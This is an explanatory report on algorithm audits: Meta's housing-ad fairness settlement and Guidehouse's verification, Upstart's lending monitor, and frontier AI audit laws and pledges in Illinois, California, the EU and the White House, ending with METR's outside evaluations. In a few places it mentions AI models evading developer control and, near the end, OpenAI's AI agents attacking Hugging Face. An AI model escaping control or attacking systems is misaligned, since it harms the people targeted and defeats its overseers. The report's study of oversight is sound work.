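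The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta would lapse at the end of 2022, returning both sides to their previous legal positions, unless they agreed on numerical targets for the new system. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension. Making the settlement depend on targets was sensible because Meta could not get its full benefit while leaving the definition of success for later.

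The system works like this:

1. It identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
2. It weights each person by the number of advertisements they saw in that time. Someone who saw 300 counts three times as much as someone who saw 100.
3. Once the advertisement is running, the system compares this benchmark with the mix of people who have actually been shown it.
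4. It raises or lowers the bids Meta places for the advertiser, so that a group that has seen too little of the advertisement becomes more likely to see it.
5. It measures again and repeats the adjustment.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and areas. The part of the system that adjusts bids doesn't receive an individual user's sex or estimated race.

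The benchmark depends on the advertiser's choices. If an advertiser picks an area where nearly everyone is white, the system's target is an audience that is nearly all white. The system corrects the skew that Meta's delivery adds but not the existing segregation.

### One advertisement through the measure

Take an invented advertisement for a flat, which Meta shows 2,000 times. Each showing is called an impression.

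| Group | Share of the eligible audience | Impressions | Actual share | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 55% | 1,240 | 62% | 7 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 340 | 17% | 3 points |
| African American | 15% | 220 | 11% | 4 points |
| Other | 10% | 200 | 10% | 0 points |

The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × (7 + 3 + 4 + 0) = 7%

Halving avoids counting each misplaced impression twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it. Meta would have to move 7% of the impressions, or 140, to match the benchmark. The advertisement therefore meets the settlement's 10% threshold but not its 5% threshold.

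Black users got 220 impressions instead of the 300 that the benchmark implies, a shortfall of about 27%, which is much larger than the 7% variance suggests. The variance summarizes the whole audience fairly but can hide severe under-delivery to a small group. If a group made up 10% of the eligible audience and Meta showed the advertisement to none of its members, the variance would still be only 10%, provided Meta did not also under-serve another group.

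### The targets and the published results

The settlement's targets set the minimum share of housing advertisements that had to stay within each threshold, so not every advertisement had to pass. The parties called this share coverage. The Justice Department (2023) gave the court separate targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions and for those with more than 1,000, which were the vast majority. This table covers those with more than 1,000. The December 2023 targets then applied for the rest of the settlement's term.

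| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, September–December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

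Meta met every target in both periods. In late 2023, it met the target for race at the 10% threshold by only 1.3 percentage points, but the margins then grew. The final targets still allowed up to 19% of these advertisements to exceed a 10% variance on race.

The Justice Department concluded in January 2023 that the new system would "substantially reduce" the variances, but the targets don't show by how much because they don't indicate how many advertisements would have passed without it. An order that requires a product change should also require a measurement from before the change.

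### What Guidehouse could verify

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm. Guidehouse had to disclose any work it had done for either side in the previous five years. It could ask for any information it considered necessary to verify whether Meta met the targets, and a dispute over a request could go to court.

Guidehouse checked each four-month period in two steps. It first created 10 million artificial users and 10,000 artificial advertisements, then compared how Meta's process and Guidehouse's own process handled them. This tested how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added up impressions. Guidehouse then took Meta's totals for each real housing advertisement and recalculated the variances and the coverage. Its results matched Meta's to the decimal place.

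The artificial test for Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (1 March 2024) produced a perfect match, but while investigating the results, Meta discovered that its real system had been drawing samples with too few users. About 90% of the samples contained at least three-quarters of the users requested, although Meta's system was designed to raise an alert if that share of samples fell below 99%. Meta had the relevant records only from 24 November, so Guidehouse estimated the effect for the whole period from about five weeks of data. Guidehouse concluded that the error was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met the targets.

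Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (30 October 2024) handled uncertain data well by counting every advertisement with suspiciously small samples or inconsistent totals as a failure, then recalculating the results. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. Other auditors could use this method, since they don't need to resolve the doubtful cases if the company passes with all of them counted against it.

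But Guidehouse had no access to records of individual impressions from real advertisements. If Meta had miscounted the people who saw an advertisement, recalculating the percentages would have reproduced the mistake. Guidehouse also did not buy test advertisements, which could have provided a separate check.

Meta faced fairly mild consequences for missing a target. It first had to explain the likely cause and how to fix it. After two missed periods in a row, the parties could begin the dispute procedure, which gave them at least 60 days to negotiate before the department could take an alleged violation to court. The court could then impose any remedy the law allowed. Meta could therefore miss its targets for most of a year before the matter reached a judge through this procedure.

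### Passing the test while reaching fewer people

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of test that Guidehouse did not run. The researchers bought 36 pairs of advertisements for things such as golf, a hair product, university courses and insurance, and ran each advertisement for a day on a $20 budget. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing, which switched on the Variance Reduction System, and left the other unlabelled. They couldn't use real housing advertisements because Meta requires advertisers to label those as housing.

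In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, it was below 5% with the system. Variance by sex was usually small even without the system.

This result is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers couldn't see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system on. Those advertisements were likely to be close to their own average anyway. Still, the system clearly had some effect on who saw the advertisements, because one for golf and one for a hair product reached similar audiences, which would not normally happen.

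The other findings don't depend on the benchmark. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. This is called levelling down, where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses, without the other group gaining. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) also warns that Meta could meet its targets this way.

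Imana and colleagues found two more weaknesses in the settlement's measure. It counts impressions instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly even. It also gives every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight, however often Meta shows it. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing advertisements followed a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, but Guidehouse could have checked for this by comparing the sizes of the advertisements that passed and failed.

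The researchers also tested whether making delivery fairer has to reduce reach. They divided a $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. Housing advertisers couldn't split their campaigns this way because the settlement bars targeting by race, but the researchers suggest that Meta could do it for them. The tests were small, and the approach would be harder with more groups, so Meta would need to try it on real housing advertisements before it could be considered a replacement for the company's system.

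They also tested Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit advertisements. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) had announced the reviewer's first favourable finding on housing and mentioned further plans for that year. The researchers ran the hair product advertisement under each label. The audience was about 43–44% Black when the advertisement was labelled as housing, close to their estimate of the benchmark, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, not far from the 60–65% without the system. The binding version seems to have worked better than the voluntary one, though one advertisement and three audiences are weak evidence.

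Meta made the required change for housing advertisements, and there is good evidence that the change met the specification. It is much less clear whether it reduced harm. Neither Guidehouse nor the researchers measured who contacted a landlord or found a home. The researchers' results also raise the possibility that some people who would have missed a housing advertisement because of bias now miss it because the advertiser's budget runs out sooner.

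### After June 2026

Meta's obligations under the settlement ran until 27 June 2026, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced a replacement. Meta may have kept the system running, but the settlement no longer requires it to do so, meet the targets or submit to a reviewer. The settlement also no longer requires Meta to maintain the 2019 targeting limits for housing.

The public record had already become sparse. The Justice Department's page for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* gives January 2025 as its last update and lists five reviews, the last covering May to August 2024. It lists none for the five later reporting periods that ended before the term did.

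The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The department had promised not to bring related claims during the term, so it could sue over later conduct, but it would have to gather new evidence without a reviewer's figures. A better settlement would have required another measurement some months after the term to show whether Meta had kept the change.

### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

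The online lender Upstart assesses borrowers using information such as education and work history, as well as credit records. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart appeared to charge a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, more than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund to appoint Relman Colfax, the law firm that worked on Facebook's civil rights audit, as a monitor.

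As with hiring tools, a lender's claim of business necessity can fail if a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. For a lending model, somebody has to build the alternatives to find out. Such a search usually goes like this:

1. Measure the gaps in approvals and prices between groups under the current model.
2. Train many alternatives, for example by removing some of the inputs, changing their weight or penalising gaps during training.
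3. Test every model on the same past loans, which were not part of its training data.
4. Look for a model with smaller gaps and comparable accuracy.

Relman Colfax published four reports. The first, in April 2021, set out its approach. The second, in November 2021, found a gap in approvals between Black and white applicants that was large enough to matter. The third, in September 2022, identified a possible alternative that would narrow the gap. The final report, in March 2024, ended in the impasse over statistical uncertainty that Bogen describes.

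In an invented example, the current model makes the wrong prediction on 800 of 10,000 past loans (8.0%), and the alternative on 830 (8.3%). The alternative also raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.75 to 0.82. Whether the alternative counts as comparably accurate can decide the case.

One method is to estimate how much the current model's score might vary by chance. With 10,000 loans, the 95% range around its score of 8.0% runs from about 7.5% to 8.5%. The alternative's 8.3% falls inside that range, so the two models look equivalent.

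The other method uses only the loans on which one model was right and the other wrong. Say there are 200 of these, and the current model was right on 115 and the alternative on 85. If the models were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a difference of √200 ≈ 14 loans. The actual difference is 30, about 2.1 times that, which is statistically significant at the 5% level, so by this method the alternative is worse.

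Each answer has a reasonable argument. A monitor could say that a lender already accepts this much uncertainty whenever it releases a model, so the lender shouldn't reject a fairer one over a difference of 0.3 percentage points. A lender could reply that even a small loss of accuracy costs investors money and means some borrowers will get loans they can't repay. If the lender accepted an "equivalent" model at each of five updates and lost 0.3 points of accuracy each time, the error rate would rise by 1.5 points.

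The lender's point about repeated losses is strong, but it supports a limit on the total loss, not a right to refuse every alternative. The second method is also better for testing whether the models really differ, since both have assessed the same loans. It can't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for fairer lending, which is a policy choice. The parties could make that choice before the search, for instance by agreeing to adopt any model that raises the ratio by at least 0.05 and the error rate by no more than half a percentage point. They would measure errors against a fixed starting model so small losses couldn't build up unnoticed.

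Relman Colfax's figures measured harm more directly than Guidehouse's, because being refused a loan matters more than not seeing an advertisement. But these figures did not settle what Upstart should do about the harm.

### What makes a target auditable

An auditor can check a required change most easily if the order supplies five things:

| Element | In the housing settlement | What can happen without it |
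| --- | --- | --- |
| A defined measure | Variance, with a formula for calculating it | The company chooses a flattering figure, as Facebook did when it cited the share of removed hate speech that its software had found first |
| A threshold | A variance of 10% or 5%, and a minimum share of advertisements within each | The parties can't agree whether a result is good enough, as with Upstart |
| A date | Targets for April, August and December 2023 | The work stays "under way" for years |
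| A data source | Meta's totals for each advertisement, plus the reviewer's right to ask for more | The auditor has to accept the company's summary |
| A consequence | An explanation and a remedy, then dispute talks and possibly a court | The company publishes a bad result and carries on, as New York City's hiring law allows |

These elements make it possible to tell whether a company has met a target, but not whether the target was worthwhile. The housing settlement had all five, and Meta could still comply with the settlement while reaching fewer people.

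One remedy is to pair each target with a second figure that must not get worse. For the housing settlement, this could have been how many people in each group an advertisement reached per dollar. Imana and colleagues similarly suggest that the system should not reduce the number of impressions.

The 2026 judgment on Meta would benefit from the same protection. Its six-hour target for answering teenagers' reports of harmful content gives the auditor a measure and a threshold. But unless the work plan defines what counts as a response, Meta might pass by sending a quick automatic reply and leaving the content up. The auditor should also check a random sample of the reports to see how many of Meta's decisions were right.

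## The laws and pledges that call for audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois's law, the first in the United States to require audits of frontier AI developers, lets each developer write much of the standard it is audited against. It then requires the developer to hire an outside auditor to check whether it met that standard. The law doesn't give the auditor a formula or a number to check, as the housing settlement did for Meta's reviewer.

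Governor JB Pritzker signed the law (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. MeriTalk reports that it had passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. California and New York already had laws covering the same companies, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows their definitions and thresholds. The main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says has "no analog in California or New York law".

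### Who needs an audit, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model needs an auditor only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could therefore train an equally dangerous model with investors' money and avoid the audit until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

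The act is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
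- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Unfair lending and discriminatory advertising, the subjects of several earlier audits, are outside this definition.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and the requirement would apply to it 90 days later. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires its first auditor late in 2028 might not publish anything until 2029.

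### What the auditor has to judge

Summaries of the law leave some doubt about what the auditor examines. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an annual audit of developers' "compliance", which could mean compliance with the whole act or only with the developer's own safety framework. The statute's answer lies between the two. The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and the section in question is Section 10. It requires a large developer to:

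1. Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk.
2. Review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
3. Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement.
4. Send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
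5. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The audit doesn't cover the protections for whistleblowers or the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, because those are in other sections. The framework must explain how the developer responds to incidents, so the auditor can check whether the developer followed its own procedure, but doesn't have to check whether it met the 72-hour deadline.

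The audits that Illinois requires don't cover incident reporting. This looks like an oversight, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law is strict enough, and one condition is that the federal law requires audits of incident reporting.

The ban on misleading statements may be the auditor's most useful criterion. If a company announces that its new model poses no serious biological risk, the auditor has reason to compare that claim with the company's test results. Meta's auditor under the 2026 judgment has no such task. A developer is protected if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the auditor would need to see the evidence to judge that too.

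### When the developer writes the standard

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased models and the use of third parties to assess risk. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

One hypothetical developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and to withhold any model that fails, but skips the test for one minor update. A second promises to "consider relevant evidence" before a release, holds a short meeting and releases a model that gives dangerous advice. An auditor could find a material deviation at the first company and none at the second, even though the second company's model is far more dangerous.

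A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to write vague promises or loosen specific ones. Publicity offers some protection, since the developer must publish and justify material changes, and customers or journalists can compare the old and new versions. The audits will also be hard to compare, because two developers could both receive favourable reports after following frameworks with very different thresholds.

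One argument for letting developers write the first version of the standard is that they know their systems best. Another is that a technical threshold a legislature fixed in 2026 might be useless by 2028, though a regulator could also update the standard. Under the Illinois act, no public body approves a framework before the auditor applies it.

### Choosing the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

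These terms are looser than those of the EU's Digital Services Act. Illinois doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve, require the state to approve the choice of auditor, or explicitly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services. It also doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The audit report must name the people involved in the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers may learn about some of these ties.

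The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditing had no such standards or practices when BABL AI carried out its hiring audits. The act doesn't specify which standards apply or what level of assurance the audit must provide, so the developer and auditor will probably decide both in their contract.

An earlier Illinois General Assembly draft required only that audits follow best practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, added tests of competence, financial interest and fees, and postponed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028.

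### What the auditor may see

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer can also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises or restricting what the auditor writes down and takes away.

Some of this is sensible, but an auditor needs notes to support a conclusion, particularly if the developer disputes it months later. The auditor could keep these notes in a secure room at the developer's offices.

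The act refers to "materials" and doesn't mention running tests on the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that tests are necessary to check whether a risk claim was misleading, but a developer could reply that its own test records are enough. An audit that only involved reading documents would probably satisfy the act. It would resemble the organisation-level audit that Gomez and colleagues describe and, like that audit, would miss faulty technical tests.

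### The report and who may read it

The report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the audit personnel and any conflicts of interest
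- the method and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The earlier draft called for any non-compliance that the auditor had identified. Under the final wording, an auditor can leave out a deviation that it considers immaterial, and the act doesn't define "material". The assessment of internal controls has no materiality limit, so an auditor can still record a pattern of small failures there.

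Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. Under the Meta judgment, the public will get only an executive summary. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

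Two state bodies receive the report: the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The act gives neither a right to the unredacted version. They can ask for access, but the developer may make the same redactions as in the public copy. The earlier draft would have given them much fuller access, allowing redactions in their copies only where federal law required them, but the May amendment removed that limit.

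State officials might still obtain the full report. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials could get one. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the attorney general might get it through a lawsuit. But officials would first have to suspect that a redaction concealed something important. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators get the complete report from the start and can judge the redactions themselves.

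### After an adverse finding

The Illinois act doesn't require a developer to change a model because of an audit. The auditor's recommendations concern the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", and the developer doesn't have to accept the recommendations or write a corrective action plan.

An adverse report can still have consequences, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. Suppose the framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, and the auditor finds that the developer skipped it for one of four models. The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if the developer had violated the act before. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that needs an audit, those penalties are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so people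 harmed by the model cannot use it to bring their own claims.

The developer also has to start complying. It could run the missing test, or it could amend the framework so that minor models no longer need one, and publish its reasons. If the model fails the test, the act itself doesn't require the developer to repair or withdraw it. The developer has a legal duty to do so only if it promised that in its framework.

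### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its freedom from control by the companies it assesses. A designated auditor can charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency will also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their work or fall short of the standards.

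The law states that developers don't have to undergo an audit to operate in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The law gives developers one incentive to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case. This might persuade a cautious company to commission a thorough audit, but it might also lead a careless company to get an audit for some protection in court.

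The January version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), which names an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. An analysis from the California State Assembly adds that the commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The enacted law has no commission and leaves the agency to convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated auditors will report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish what they find at particular companies.

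The second law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

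Earlier versions would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months before and after an audit. Under the final version, an auditor could apparently apply for a job with the company within days of finishing a favourable report, unless the agency treats this as a breach of the general rule on independence. The shorter ban makes it easier to recruit people with experience inside developers, but a bar on moving straight to the client would have excluded little of that expertise.

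A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois might choose one that California has designated, as evidence of the auditor's competence. But California's criteria aren't due until the day the Illinois audits begin, and its register comes a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have to show their competence without either.

Like the Illinois law, the older frontier AI laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework. Neither requires an independent party to check that a developer follows its framework, so outsiders depend mostly on the developer's reports, whistleblowers and state investigations.

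### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and reduce those risks. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The EU's code of practice for these developers requires an outside evaluator, though the Act itself does not.

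A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to evaluate its model itself and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it too, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside evaluation of a risk if it can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no suitable evaluators, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

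An evaluator under the code tests what the model can do, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. The evaluators' reports go to the European Commission's AI Office with the developer's model report, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to comply with the AI Act.

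Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

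Articles 92 and 93 come closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, where the company didn't choose the examiner and had reason to fear the regulator. But they are discretionary, so a developer could go years without an evaluation, whereas the Illinois act requires every large developer to have an audit each year.

### Washington's voluntary accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). The White House then wrote a framework for vetting models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model had to do to pass, even if the reviews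 are rigorous.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
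2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to agree on standards. Each can presumably choose its own auditor, who will judge controls the company designed. The four commitments don't define independence, set a deadline or include a promise to publish any findings.

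The accord goes further than the Illinois act on repairs, though. Its signatories promise to fix the problems that their teams and auditors identify, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring they do. If they keep this promise, a voluntary audit could lead to more changes than the compulsory one.

The accord is hard to enforce. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its 2012 case against Facebook. But a breach of a commitment to "robust" controls is hard to prove, and a company can later drop a voluntary commitment, as Facebook did with parts of its civil rights programme.

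The accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law may make sense. Members of Congress have proposed parts of such a law. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance of AI systems, which would give auditors a common method without requiring audits. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers of advanced AI take part in a federal testing programme before release, with the government doing most of the testing. Neither bill appears to have passed.

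### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Legal force | Who selects the auditor | Criterion | Publication | Duty to correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report | None to change a model, unless the framework promises it |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary audits; the state designates auditors | The developer | Standards the state has yet to identify | Auditors' yearly reports on their methods, not on each company | None |
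| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration of auditors from 2029 | The company under audit | State law | Register of auditors | None |
| Earlier California and New York laws | Compulsory framework, no audit | Nobody | None for an auditor | The developer's framework | None arising from an audit |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | The developer | The code's rules on systemic risk | Summary where needed | Developers commit to keep risk acceptable |
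| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | The Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission | The AI Act | No automatic public report | The Commission may ask for a repair or withdrawal, backed by fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | The company's own controls | None promised | Promised, but not enforceable under the accord |

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the state laws argue that companies shouldn't grade their own safety. MLex (2026) linked this view to cases where AI agents surprised the companies that built them. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen defended her law as a way to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses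 depend on, according to Citizen Portal.

AI developers need outside checks, as companies' accounts do, but auditing AI is harder than that comparison suggests. An accountant can check a company's reported cash against its bank records, while an AI auditor has no equivalent record for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

At the same hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. It predicted that a register would produce inconsistent audits and distrust. This serious objection applies even more to Illinois, which will require audits even if nobody has agreed on a method. The final California laws partly address the objection by requiring the state to identify standards for designating auditors before the register opens.

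Waiting until the standards are complete would limit what auditors learn, because they find out which tests are useful partly by carrying out audits, and few companies will pay for difficult audits while they are optional. Illinois could reduce the risk of poor early audits by publishing guidance before 2028 on sample sizes, evidence and what counts as a material deviation. The state's emergency management agency must also recommend any updates to the act in a yearly report, the first due by January 2029, which gives legislators a regular chance to correct the act.

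State and federal officials also disagree over who should regulate AI developers. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, and that its law adds to a patchwork of state rules. Pritzker agrees that Congress ought to act, but he told reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois. The patchwork is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because the three states use much the same definitions and Illinois would accept an equivalent federal audit. A developer would need separate audits only if another state adopted an incompatible requirement.

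The cost of audits is unlikely to deter developers with over $500 million in revenue, and Illinois will also charge them for running the scheme. California's costs are less certain. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The final law charges auditors registration fees, which could discourage small firms and academics if the agency sets them too high.

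Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and expects more requirements to follow. In Illinois, compulsory audits of frontier developers will begin in 2028 at the earliest. Before then, the companies can strengthen their frameworks or remove promises that an auditor could find they had broken.

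## How frontier AI audits are done now, and what stronger ones would need

Illinois won't require audits of frontier AI developers until 2028, but outsiders already examine some of these companies by agreement. They test models before release, review developers' own risk reports, and sometimes investigate after an incident. METR, a research organisation, does all three. In 2024 it warned against mistaking its evaluations for oversight.

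The table compares three of METR's reviews from 2026. In September, METR (2026) summarised a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

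| | Test before release | Assessment at Anthropic | Investigation at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How it began | Agreement with Anthropic | Invitation from Anthropic | Agreement with OpenAI after the attack |
| Payment | None | None | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Time | Ten business days of access | 12 August to 29 October | Six days on site |
| Access | Queries to the model | Internal data, results from unreleased models, staff interviews | About 1,300 records of agents' work, the agents' messages, nine researchers |
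| Developer's rights over the text | Review and edit the summary | Redact non-public information | Redact non-public information and comment on drafts |
| Limits METR stated | No check on Anthropic's risk thresholds or on the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) | Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations | Narrow scope, and heavy reliance on AI to analyse the records |

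METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access and free model use from the companies it examines.

### Tests before release

Outside evaluators usually give a model questions, tasks or scenarios and study its responses, looking for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) describes a cycle of testing and fixing before the developer decides whether to release the model.

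METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks to test whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was based on a popular contest to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance to edit it. This was an evaluation rather than an audit because METR wasn't checking a threshold, so no result could have counted as a failure.

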